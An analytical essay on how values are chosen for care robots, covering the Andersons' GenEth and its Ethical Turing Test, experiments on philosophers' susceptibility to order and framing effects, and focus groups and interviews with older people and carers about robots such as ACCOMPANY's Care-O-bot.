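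Sorting lets the rule choose actions as well as forbid them. In an invented scenario in the paper, ETHEL, a robot in an assisted living facility, charges its batteries until helping residents ranks higher. When a resident in a conversation puts off taking a comfort medicine, ETHEL accepts this because respect for autonomy outranks a small benefit. Later the resident ignores a second reminder. By then a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so preventing harm ranks highest and ETHEL tells a nurse.

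Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe versions for a simulated and a physical robot. Their work shows that a learned rule can control a machine, which is an advance on a list of principles. The quality of the behaviour still depends on scores that somebody has to supply. ETHEL's decision to fetch a nurse depends on the doctor's warning about pain, and if that warning were wrong or outdated, the same rule would produce a worse result.

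### Would ethicists agree about machines?

The Andersons reject the view that moral judgments are relative to a person or society. They think ethicists agree about many cases, and that this agreement is easy to miss because people discuss the difficult cases and ignore the settled ones. They also expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

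They offer little direct support for this last claim, but it has some merit. When two people are in conflict, much of the dispute is about whose interests should give way. A robot has no comfort or career to protect, so nobody needs to ask how much inconvenience it should put up with for a patient's sake.

That only helps when the robot deals with one person. A care robot often deals with both a resident and a nurse, or a resident and their daughter, just as the cleaning robot deals with both Mara and Jonas. Deciding whether it should report a resident's refusal to a nurse means deciding how much say the nurse should have over the resident, which is an old question about how people should treat one another.

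Anderson and Anderson think it unwise to let autonomous systems operate in areas where ethicists cannot reach consensus. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that machines may sometimes have to choose, since not choosing is itself a choice. This objection is strong when a robot is already at work in a patient's room, but weaker against the Andersons' advice not to put it there, although following that advice would also deprive patients who would have benefited from the robot.

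Hooker and Kim would rather avoid ethicists' intuitions altogether. They derive rules from a consistency requirement that the reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting fails this test. If every driver did so, the city would crack down, and he could no longer count on going unpunished. The method needs no vote among ethicists, but somebody still has to judge the right level of generality for describing the driver's reasons. Hooker and Kim also don't analyse what it means for one action to "interfere" with another.

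Another possibility is to give a robot cases drawn from several ethical frameworks. Chen, Arkin and colleagues take this approach in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* because there is no agreement on a correct moral theory.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence. A machine passes if enough of its answers to questions about ethical dilemmas match an ethicist's. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to reconsider a patient's treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The system's choices matched 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%.

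One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

All five ethicists gave the same answer on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority sided with the system on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson take this as evidence of consensus on all 28, but the pattern of dissent suggests weaker agreement. Those 11 questions drew 17 dissenting answers, with no more than two dissenters on any question, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions. The majority on more than a fifth of the test therefore depended on the person working on the project.

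About 60% of the questions were also training cases. GenEth builds its rule to fit the verdicts on those cases, so a match there shows only that the outside ethicists agreed with the verdicts the program had received. The few remaining questions test whether the rule extends to new cases. Two of these were about driving, and one of the two was a close variant of a training case about a bale of hay on the road. The overall figure of 88% combines both kinds of question.

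A test like this also cannot show that the answers are right. If ethicists share a blind spot, they will pass it on through the training cases and then approve it in the test. No one took part as a patient or nurse, so nobody could object that the right feature was missing. Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score just by rewording the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. That would be reasonable if the ethicists had misread the questions, but it would also steer them towards the features the system already uses.

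The test slightly supports the claim about machines. The ethicists disagreed most about treatment decisions, where the question was whether a *health care worker* should try again to change a patient's mind, and agreed more clearly in the areas better suited to machines. But Anderson and Anderson consider the treatment question more ethically sensitive anyway, which could also explain the disagreement. A fair comparison would ask about the same refusal twice, once with a nurse and once with a robot.

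### Are ethicists moral experts?

Even perfect agreement among ethicists would matter little if their verdicts were no better than anyone else's. The Andersons think the verdicts are better. Hooker and Kim quote them referring to "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and saying that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. The Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* notes that this puts the Andersons at odds with researchers who would take moral standards from popular opinion.

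Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Moral Experts* is the classic defence of moral expertise. Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without that training and time. He reasoned that moral questions are hard, and that people usually get better at hard things by studying them. He did not claim that philosophers are infallible or better people.

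David Archard replied to this line of thought in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that philosophers build moral theories out of common-sense morality and test the theories against it. Everyone has common-sense morality, so philosophers have no special knowledge of the material they start from. Similarly, a linguist can explain English grammar far better than most speakers, but has to trust ordinary speakers on whether a sentence sounds right.

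Archard's argument is relevant to GenEth because the program's main input is a verdict on which action is better, and on Archard's view philosophers have no special standing to make that kind of judgment. The argument does not rule out that philosophers reason better than others, since people with the same starting point can differ a lot in how well they reason from it.

The disagreement is partly about what a moral expert would be. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* distinguishes a highly theoretical conception of the moral expert from one based on skill in acting well. Laypeople seem to lean towards the practical conception. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and consider formal training less important than for other kinds of expert. Residents of a care home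 might therefore trust a kind nurse's verdict more than a philosopher's. Professional judges, whom laypeople had suggested as moral experts, did not describe themselves that way or believe strongly that moral expertise exists.

### Order and wording change philosophers' verdicts

Singer's claim is partly testable. If training improves moral judgment, philosophers' verdicts should depend less on irrelevant factors, such as which case they read first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The scenarios concerned killing as a means versus as a side effect, doing harm versus allowing it, and whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy. The order changed the answers by a similar amount in all three groups.

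Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), was a more favorable test of expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

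The participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people. In one version, a person can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, a person can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Among all participants, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the push case came first. When a trapdoor replaced the push, the share rose similarly, from 46% to 70%.

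Philosophers, including ethics specialists, were about as susceptible to the order effect as everyone else. Across both pairs of cases, 26% of the ethics specialists rated the acts as equal when the switch came first, against 56% when it came last. The figures for the other philosophers were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among specialists could be chance, but there is certainly no sign that they were steadier. People who were familiar with the problem or claimed a stable opinion on it were no less susceptible. Enforced reflection roughly doubled the time people spent on each case but did not remove the order effect.

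Wording had an even larger influence. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people if nothing is done. One programme would certainly save 200, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

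People's second answers moved towards what they had chosen first. If some participants had simply read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option reasonable, the wording should have had the same influence whether a scenario came first or second.

This matters for the medication rule because any harm outweighs a patient's refusal, but only a large benefit does. If a medicine relieves mild discomfort, an ethicist who describes it as bringing comfort will enter a small benefit, and the robot will respect the refusal. An ethicist who describes the same case as preventing discomfort will enter a harm, and the robot will call the nurse. GenEth can catch contradictions between cases with identical scores, but it would not flag this one because the two descriptions produce different scores.

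The order of training cases could matter too, especially because GenEth seeks cases that conflict with earlier ones. A developer could reduce the risk by asking several ethicists separately, shuffling the cases, and keeping only verdicts that stay the same when the cases are reworded.

These results partly favor the Andersons' approach. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used famously difficult cases, and order affected ratings of the clearer case less. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, it changed the average rating of flipping the switch by a full point (3.2 against 4.2), but that of pushing the hiker, the clearer case, by only 0.3. Order may have even less effect on judgments about whether to call a nurse when a patient is in danger. The 2012 study also found that order affected whether philosophers accepted a general principle, the doctrine of double effect (62% accepted it in one order and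 46% in the other), but the 2015 study did not reproduce this.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested a broader set of biases. They randomly assigned moral philosophers and laypeople to a positive or a negative wording of five scenarios. In one, Carl can make a noise that will divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and participants rated whether he should. The positive wording described the result as saving the swimmers, and the negative wording described it as killing the fisherman.

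Across the five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was smaller on philosophers, but not by a statistically significant amount. By a strict standard, philosophers were biased only in a scenario like the disease problem, while laypeople were biased in that one and in the shark case. The shark result suggests an advantage for philosophers, but Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged in reply to a question that it would lose its significance after correcting for the number of scenarios tested. They still expected it to hold up. Nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist.

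The evidence for other supposed biases is weaker. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in *Moral Intuitions* (2013) that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group and think it is probably not real.

These experiments test quick verdicts on short scenarios, which are only part of what ethicists do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. That skill helps when GenEth flags a contradiction and somebody has to find the missing feature. The evidence gives much less reason to prefer an ethicist to a nurse for telling the program which action is better.

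### Philosophers judge everyday driving

Trolley problems are also a poor guide to ordinary traffic, where most decisions concern yellow lights and lane changes. *Morality on the road* (2025), a study by researchers mainly at North Carolina State University, asked philosophers about these smaller decisions. It tested the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which holds that people judge conduct by combining the person's character and intentions (the agent), whether the person followed the rules (the deed), and the outcome (the consequences).

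The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through a mailing list and departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 306 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 32 who gave the same answer throughout a set of questions, leaving 274.

Each participant read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. In the other, a son who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the animal hospital, obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. Each story had eight versions (a 2 × 2 × 2 design) because the driver's character, the action and the outcome each had two options. Participants saw one version of each story, in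 random order, and rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10.

Following the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. In the school story, an abusive parent who sped up averaged 2.9 and a caring parent who stopped averaged 7.8. A caring parent who sped up averaged 4.6, almost the same as the 4.7 for an abusive parent who stopped. These effects also depended on one another. Across both stories, a good outcome added about two points for a driver of good character but less than one for a driver of bad character.

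The researchers expected these weights to depend on which moral theory a philosopher held. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on happiness, would care most about the outcome. A deontologist, who judges them by duties and rules, would care most about the yellow light, and a virtue ethicist about the parent's character. The researchers found no significant differences of this kind, and in the school story the estimated effects were close to zero. They think this points to a possible "universal core" of moral judgment about traffic, which would make it easier to write widely acceptable rules for self-driving cars.

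The null result is too weak to support that conclusion, partly because the study's method of sorting people by theory was unreliable. Participants rated 11 statements about what matters in moral situations, and a computer sorted them into three groups by their answers. They did not name the theory they held. The scale had a reliability of 0.635, where 1 is perfect consistency and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Unreliable sorting puts people in the wrong groups, which makes real differences between the groups harder to detect.

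The groups look like a weak basis for comparison. The "virtue ethics" group contained 58% of the participants, and on average they rated all three kinds of consideration highly (6.0 out of 7 for character, 5.9 for consequences and 5.5 for duties). They may have thought that all three matter, in which case there is no reason to expect them to favour character. The deontology group had only 37 members, fewer than five for each of the eight versions of a story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

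The evidence also comes largely from the school story, which is about a parent at a yellow light. A model with all the components and groups explained about 49% of the variation in ratings for that story. For the cat story, it explained about 8% and was not statistically significant, and the researchers dropped that story from their later analyses. The finding may not extend to other driving decisions, such as merging or overtaking.

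Groups can also have similar average answers even when their members disagree. The study found more variation within the groups than between them, so two virtue ethicists could differ from each other more than the average virtue ethicist differed from the average utilitarian. A developer seeking consensus among ethicists would need individual philosophers to give similar answers, and this result suggests that many did not.

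Applying the ratings to a self-driving car raises further difficulties, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The drivers in the stories were human, and a car can't be a caring or abusive parent. Participants also knew how each trip ended, whereas a car has to act on the risk beforehand. A driver who speeds through a yellow light takes the same risk whether or not they crash.

Finally, the study had no comparison group of laypeople, so it cannot show whether philosophers judge traffic differently from other people, let alone better. If everyone weighs character, rules and outcomes in the same way, a developer gains nothing by asking philosophers rather than anyone else. The researchers suggest giving similar stories to taxi drivers, police officers and students, which would at least show whether philosophers' judgments differ from theirs.

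## What have focus groups said about the values of care robots?

Ethicists can check their judgments about a robot by asking the people who would live or work with it. Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, ethicists at British universities, did this for ACCOMPANY, a European project that ran from 2011 to 2014 and developed a home robot for older people. They listed and ranked six values, then had older people and carers discuss situations in which those values conflict.

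The project used the Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm and a tablet screen that can fetch things, give reminders and call for help. Its intended user lives alone and can still make decisions, but has declining health and a memory that is starting to fail.

### Six values, with autonomy on top

Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, define the six values roughly as follows:

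- **Autonomy:** setting one's own goals in life and choosing how to pursue them.
- **Independence:** carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- **Enablement:** having the means to reach one's goals, which for this robot mostly meant helping people regain everyday skills.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain and harm.
- **Privacy:** pursuing one's goals unobserved.
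- **Social connectedness:** keeping in regular touch with friends and family, and being able to meet new people safely.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse. A woman who decides what to eat but can't carry her shopping has autonomy but not independence. A robot that fetches everything she asks for supports her autonomy, but she may lose the ability to fetch things herself.

Draper and Sorell put autonomy first because public policy aims to let older people run their own lives, as other adults do, for as long as possible. Other adults may legally make foolish choices, so anyone who wants to restrict an older person should ask whether they could justify the same restriction to someone in middle age. Draper and Sorell ranked safety from serious harm nearly as high, partly because a disabling injury leaves a person more dependent and with fewer choices.

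### The groups and the scenarios

*Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people and gives a breakdown of them. A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few people, which researchers record and analyse for themes. Informal carers are relatives or friends who provide unpaid care.

| | France | Netherlands | UK | Total |
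|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people (aged 62 to 95) | 19 in 3 groups | 10 in 2 groups | 26 in 4 groups | 55 in 9 groups |
| Informal carers | 15 in 3 groups | 11 in 2 groups | 4 in 1 group | 30 in 6 groups |
| Paid carers | 18 in 3 groups | 14 in 2 groups | 6 in 1 group | 38 in 6 groups |

The study is large for its kind, but its evidence about British carers comes from only ten people. The categories also overlap, since several of the older people had cared for someone.

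Most of the focus group participants in Jenkins and Draper's *Care, monitoring, and companionship* (2015) came from panels of potential users that the project had already set up, and some had taken part in earlier sessions. Most had seen the robot in person, while those in Birmingham watched a video. People who join these panels probably mind robots less than other people their age.

Every group discussed the same four invented people, each of whom has a Care-O-bot at home:

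- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. The robot keeps suggesting walks to the window. She ignores it, because walking hurts and she is afraid of falling, and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing once a month with a childhood friend who is in poor health. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Frank says he is too old to make new friends.
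- Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. She upsets her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to work for her. The robot withholds help until she says please and thank you, and she wants someone to reprogram it.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want his family alerted. He also plays online poker through the robot and often loses money.

Local moderators led the discussions in the participants' own languages, using a shared list of questions. Draper and Sorell then coded twelve transcripts, six in English and six translated from French and Dutch, by labelling passages by theme. They looked for the six values and for other themes. Colleagues in France and the Netherlands coded the remaining nine transcripts and noted anything that did not fit.

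The people who had proposed the six values therefore also decided which remarks were about them. Nobody in the older people's groups used the word "autonomy". *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues) applied it to remarks about respecting people's wishes, letting them control what happens to them, and not treating them like children. That is a reasonable reading, but someone else might have classed the last of these as remarks about dignity. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports that the two coders largely agreed, although nobody formally measured this.

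### Louis and the fall alarm

When Louis falls, he can usually get up with the robot's help. But recently he lay on the floor for several hours, could not reach the toilet and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already bring him food, clean and do his laundry, took turns staying with him until he recovered. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but Louis doesn't want them rushing round every time.

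Draper and Sorell found that the prevailing view in every type of group was that the robot should call for help even against Louis's wishes, so autonomy did not always come first. The most common proposal was a delay that gives Louis time to get up by himself. He could choose how long the robot waits, within narrow limits, and perhaps whom it calls, which need not be his daughters-in-law, but he could not stop it from calling someone.

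Participants gave several reasons. Some imagined the robot as a human carer doing nothing while Louis lay on the floor. Others saw it as a safety net that nobody should be able to remove. One paid carer in Hertfordshire treated the alarm as the minimum condition for continuing to support Louis at home.

The groups did not agree on the longest delay Louis should be able to set. One Dutch paid carer suggested an alarm after he had stayed in the same spot for ten minutes, while others referred vaguely to the point when he would come to harm. A ten-minute limit might bring his family round while he is still struggling to his feet, and a limit of several hours could allow another infection. In van de Poel's terms, the participants roughly agreed on the values but left their specification open.

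The story also favours the alarm, because participants had just read that Louis lay on the floor for hours and became ill. They might have been more willing to let him switch the alarm off if he had always managed to get up, but the study did not include a version like that.

Participants were more inclined to let Louis take risks with his money. Jenkins and Draper quote people who thought his gambling was up to him as long as he was mentally capable. Some paid carers suspected that the family was protecting its inheritance, but some older participants thought the family had a legitimate interest, since his relatives would have to deal with the consequences if he lost his house.

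### Autonomy in the other scenarios

Except in the fall case, participants usually put the older person's wishes first if the person was of sound mind. They liked reminders to take prescribed medicine, but many objected to a robot trying to change someone's diet, drinking or smoking. Some worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch her a drink, so safety could also be a reason for the robot to obey.

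The older people's groups disagreed about Nina's case. A French participant said that the daughter could visit less often if she disliked her mother's behaviour. A British participant found it infantilising for a machine to demand a "please" before bringing a cup of tea. The Dutch groups were more willing to let the robot encourage good manners, but they included only ten older people, too few to show a national difference.

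Older participants mostly accepted that a nurse or doctor could see health data from the robot. They were less sure about relatives seeing it. Paid carers thought such data could be useful, but some feared that the robot would also record how they did their jobs.

The discussions supported some of the six values more than others. Hardly anyone spoke about independence separately from autonomy, and social connectedness was not prominent in the paid carers' groups, but Draper and Sorell kept both values on the list.

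### How older people and carers differed

According to Draper and Sorell, all three types of group looked for a solution everyone could accept, but in different ways. Older people tended to suggest compromises, and one proposed that Frank get a "taste" of the forum before rejecting it. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might eventually have to give in. Paid carers talked about negotiation. One wanted Marie to be able to move her exercise times to fit around other things she wanted to do.

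This division may be less clear than it sounds. Draper and Sorell's example of carers' persuasion is a suggestion that Frank's daughter pretend to press a wrong button on the robot, so that he sees the forum as if by accident. They attribute the suggestion to an informal carer, but the quotation's label places the speaker in a French group of older people, and Draper and colleagues include the same remark in a paper that covers only older people's groups.

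The suggestion also points to a difference between the participants and the ethicists. People in all types of group accepted trickery as a way to persuade Frank, as long as he could still refuse. Draper and Sorell point out that moral philosophers usually think deceiving people undermines their autonomy. A developer who read only that participants "prioritised autonomy" could easily miss this difference.

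Paid carers were the least willing to yield to the older person, but they were not especially sympathetic to the family either. Their main concern was fairness among clients, because extra time with one person makes a carer late for the next. Some also thought that forcing older people to do things wouldn't work. Draper and colleagues observe that these carers might have accepted force if it did work, so their view was not quite an objection to force.

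Carers also expected older people to resist robots more than the older participants did. A Dutch informal carer predicted that their father would just tell someone to switch the device off. The older participants had misgivings about particular things the robot might do, but they didn't object to having one in the home. Most of them belonged to the project's user panels, so this doesn't show that carers are wrong about older people in general, but it is a good reason not to let carers answer for them.

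Participants of every type doubted that a robot could persuade anyone. They thought persuasion requires a person who can explain, coax and notice when to stop. Some saw an advantage in a robot's ability to repeat itself indefinitely, but Draper and Sorell warn that wearing people down until they comply is closer to coercion than persuasion.

### Servant, nurse or companion

Participants often settled difficult cases by giving the robot a role. A servant does as it is told, so the robot should obey Nina however rude she is. A carer does not leave someone on the floor, so it should call for help when Louis can't get up. A nurse would not suggest a game of poker, so the robot should not provide one, although Louis could gamble by other means.

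These arguments are less informative than they look, because the scenarios did not assign the robot a role and participants did not stick to one. Draper and Sorell conclude that people picked whichever role supported the answer they wanted to reach, so calling the robot a nurse did not help them decide how to rank Louis's values.

Fixing roles in advance could still help. Draper and colleagues suggest giving each robot a clear role and perhaps using several simple robots instead of one versatile machine. A householder would then know, for example, that the medical robot reports to the nurse but the robot for playing poker doesn't.

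### Holding people to an agreement

Some participants assumed the older person had agreed to conditions before the robot arrived. One older Dutch participant said about Marie, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," and concluded that she should accept what it does. Many thought whoever paid for the robot could take it away from someone who refused to cooperate with it.

Draper and Sorell had already suggested something similar, and they think such agreements respect autonomy because people can bind themselves by their own choices. Whether they do depends on how free the choice was. One older British participant said she was assuming that nobody had told Marie to either take the robot or go into a care home. An informal carer imagined Louis signing an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home. If a care home is the alternative, his signature is weak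 evidence that he accepts the alarm.

Draper and Sorell propose safeguards for such agreements. The provider would explain what the robot can do, ask which functions the older person would find useful, and explain how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. The person would have a trial period with the robot and perhaps another without it. They could normally veto sharing data with particular relatives or professionals. If they repeatedly ignored the agreement, the provider would discuss the evidence with them before deciding whether to remove the robot.

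If the provider takes the robot back once the user has recovered, as a hospital does with crutches, a user who has grown fond of it has a reason not to recover. Draper and colleagues therefore want the terms of removal settled before the robot arrives.

### What changed in the framework

Draper and Sorell kept all six values, added none, and left autonomy at the top. They concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed, but this is a modest change, since they had already ranked safety from serious harm just below autonomy.

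In their view, the framework needed operationalisation more than revision. Operationalisation means turning an abstract value into something people can build, check or measure. The agreement was their main proposal, but Draper and Sorell also suggested changes to the robot:

- An "ask me later" button would let users put off a prompt unless there was a medical reason for its timing.
- The tablet would no longer show a sad face when a user declined a suggestion.
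- Users might be able to pause the robot's monitoring for short periods. The drawback is that an abusive carer could pressure them into doing so.

They submitted these suggestions in October 2014, just after the three-year ACCOMPANY project ended, so the project itself had little chance to act on them.

The focus groups are better evidence for Draper and Sorell's ranking of their six values than for the completeness of the list. Participants could reject the ranking, and partly did so over the fall alarm, but they had much less opportunity to show that a value was missing because the scenarios were written to bring out conflicts among those six. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that this "will almost certainly have biased the results". They suggest that a robot programmed to express affection, for example, might have led people to mention other values. They also left out homes with several users.

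Some themes went beyond the list. Participants discussed whether the robot was worth its cost, but Draper and Sorell did not add cost-effectiveness, noting that public money will not pay for every care robot. Jenkins and Draper report that participants also discussed whether it matters who intervenes to keep an older person safe, and whether the person intervening is a blood relative. The claim that no entirely new values emerged therefore depends partly on what counts as a value.

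### Twenty-two values in a Swiss nursing home

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) gave participants more freedom to name their own values. They studied plans for a robot that would find nursing home residents, remind them about therapy and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

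Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers first asked what mattered in each of the robot's six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over to the therapist. They then showed participants 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked them to choose the three most important values for each task. After the interviews, they held two 90-minute focus groups, one mainly for staff and one in which three residents saw a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

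The researchers ended up with 22 values: the 14 on the cards, plus care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality (meeting each person's needs and preferences), trust and safety.

Participants chose every card, which Zhong and Schmiedel take as support for their original list. But each participant could make 18 choices from 14 cards, so an unused card would have been surprising. Zhong and Schmiedel also use Friedman's broad definition of a value, which can include efficiency and competence. Draper and Sorell were looking for ethical values, so a longer list doesn't prove that theirs was wrong.

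How often participants mentioned a value does not show whether it should take priority when values conflict. Participants mentioned autonomy less often than safety, probably because autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety mattered throughout. When a resident refused, autonomy conflicted with care, because staff and relatives thought therapy was good for the residents. Every type of participant agreed that the resident had the final say, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try some encouragement first.

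A more contentious conflict, between autonomy and safety, arose when residents wanted to return from therapy alone. One caregiver argued that safety should come first for residents who cannot judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel's own proposal is less strict than what the caregiver asked for. The robot would try to negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. As in the compromise for Louis, the resident gets her way but cannot keep it private.

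Several findings concern matters that the six-value list covers poorly or not at all:

- **Calmness.** Participants wanted the robot to move and speak slowly and give residents time, because a fright or a rush could upset or endanger them. Calmness was already on the cards, but Zhong and Schmiedel had not expected it to matter so much.
- **Collaboration.** Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused therapy or felt unwell, and to pass information between them.
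- **Trust.** Participants wanted a robot that did its job reliably. One resident also expected it to keep conversations confidential, which conflicts with the staff's wish for reports. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask residents before sharing information about their health.
- **Relatives' privacy.** All three relatives opposed giving the robot information about the family to use in small talk.

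The relatives are indirect stakeholders. A resident might enjoy talking about her grandchildren, so a study that consulted only residents could have recommended that the robot learn the grandchildren's names.

Residents also disagreed about privacy when the robot came to their door. One was happy for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. The study included only five residents from one nursing home, too few to tell which preference is more common, but their disagreement shows that a single default would bother somebody.

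### Who owns the robot?

Wellbeing robots coach people through mental exercises, such as mindfulness or positive psychology. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people at the University of Cambridge about them. Six visitors to a science festival tried a short exercise with one of two small robots. Twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science watched a video.

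Participants filled in a worksheet with prompts about physical safety, data security, transparency, equality, emotions and the robot's influence on behaviour. They also talked with the researchers, who took notes instead of recording so that people could speak freely. The researchers grouped the answers under four questions: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know that, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why it should be a robot at all.

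When discussing safety, participants worried more about emotional harm than injury, such as a person growing attached to a robot that cannot return the affection, or telling it too much. They also questioned who the robot is for, asking why robots are always white and whether advice designed for Western users would suit anyone else. One participant pointed out that the price determines who the robot can help.

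When asked about ownership, the academics said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data. They feared that they would have to "perform a type of wellness" at work, and that a company could use the robot to silence complaints. They were more inclined to trust a healthcare provider. The same robot could therefore be acceptable or threatening depending on who supplied it.

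As in ACCOMPANY, the researchers' materials steered the discussion, but this time two participants objected that the worksheet left out the use of robots in offices or the wider context. The researchers responded by going beyond its six topics. The sample was small, and the most critical remarks about employers came from a group of four academics. Most participants were not recruited as users or providers of care, so the study is more useful for identifying questions than for estimating how many older people share them.

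Some of these questions had also come up in ACCOMPANY. Its proposed agreement covers who may see the robot's data, and its paid carers raised fairness and their own privacy. None of these concerns fits easily into the six values, because each value describes something good for the person who has the robot. The list covers a conflict between Louis's safety and his autonomy, but not his daughters-in-law's free time, a nurse's wish not to be recorded, or the claims of another client waiting for help.

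It also leaves out ownership, which could determine how Louis's alarm works. If his daughters-in-law bought the robot, they could insist on a two-minute delay. A health authority that lent it to him might choose ten minutes. If Louis paid for it himself, he could reasonably ask why anyone else should set a limit.

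## What can focus groups and surveys establish about values, and what can they not?

A designer who wants Louis's robot to call for help after he has lain on the floor for ten minutes could cite the ACCOMPANY focus groups, or run a survey and report a percentage. Either could easily support the claim that people care about this issue. Showing that people rank safety above autonomy requires a good deal more evidence. No elicitation method (a procedure for finding out what people value) can establish on its own that the robot should call.

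### "These considerations matter to people"

Focus groups are well suited to showing that a concern exists. If one paid carer worries that the robot will record how she works, a designer who hadn't thought of that learns of it and can act on it without knowing what percentage of carers share the worry.

It is harder to show that a list of concerns is complete. Researchers often keep holding groups until new ones stop producing new themes, a point they call saturation. Some simple arithmetic shows what this can miss. Suppose a concern would come up in a share *p* of all the groups a researcher could convene. The chance that *n* independent groups all miss it is

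$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a concern comes up in half of all focus groups, a study with three groups has a one in eight chance of missing it. If it comes up in a tenth of groups, the chance of missing it is 73% with three groups and 35% with ten. A few groups will therefore usually find common concerns but can easily miss a minority's. ACCOMPANY held nine groups with older people but only one with informal carers in Britain, so it could well have missed a concern specific to those carers.

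The formula also assumes that the concern can come up in the discussion. ACCOMPANY's scenarios brought out conflicts among six values that the researchers had already chosen. If the scenarios leave no room for a topic, *p* is close to zero, and changing the scenarios would help more than adding a hundred groups.

Group discussion also makes it hard to tell who thinks what. Someone who disagrees with a confident neighbour, or with their own manager, may keep quiet, and people who nod after someone speaks may agree or may only be polite. The moderator also influences what gets said by choosing whom to ask next and which remarks to follow up. Individual interviews avoid the pressure of the group but lose the arguments that arise when people contradict one another. The Swiss nursing home study used both, with interviews first. Researchers can also ask participants to write down an answer before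 and after the discussion, which shows how much their answers changed.

### "This is what they mean by privacy"

Ipsos MORI's *Driverless Futures?* reports that between 40% and 60% of people worldwide are concerned about data protection and security in connected or autonomous cars. That figure is of little use to a carmaker because it doesn't show what specifically worries people. A driver might object to the manufacturer storing records of her journeys, the police requesting them, or a hacker reading them.

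In longer discussions held as part of British public dialogues, people wanted their data shared if the public would benefit. But Ipsos MORI adds that most people worldwide don't know how companies and governments use their data, and don't trust them with it. A designer who had only the percentage might block all sharing. Hearing the discussions would lead them to ask who receives the data and why. Ipsos MORI sells both qualitative and quantitative research, so it has an interest in arguing that the two are equally important, but the privacy example supports the claim.

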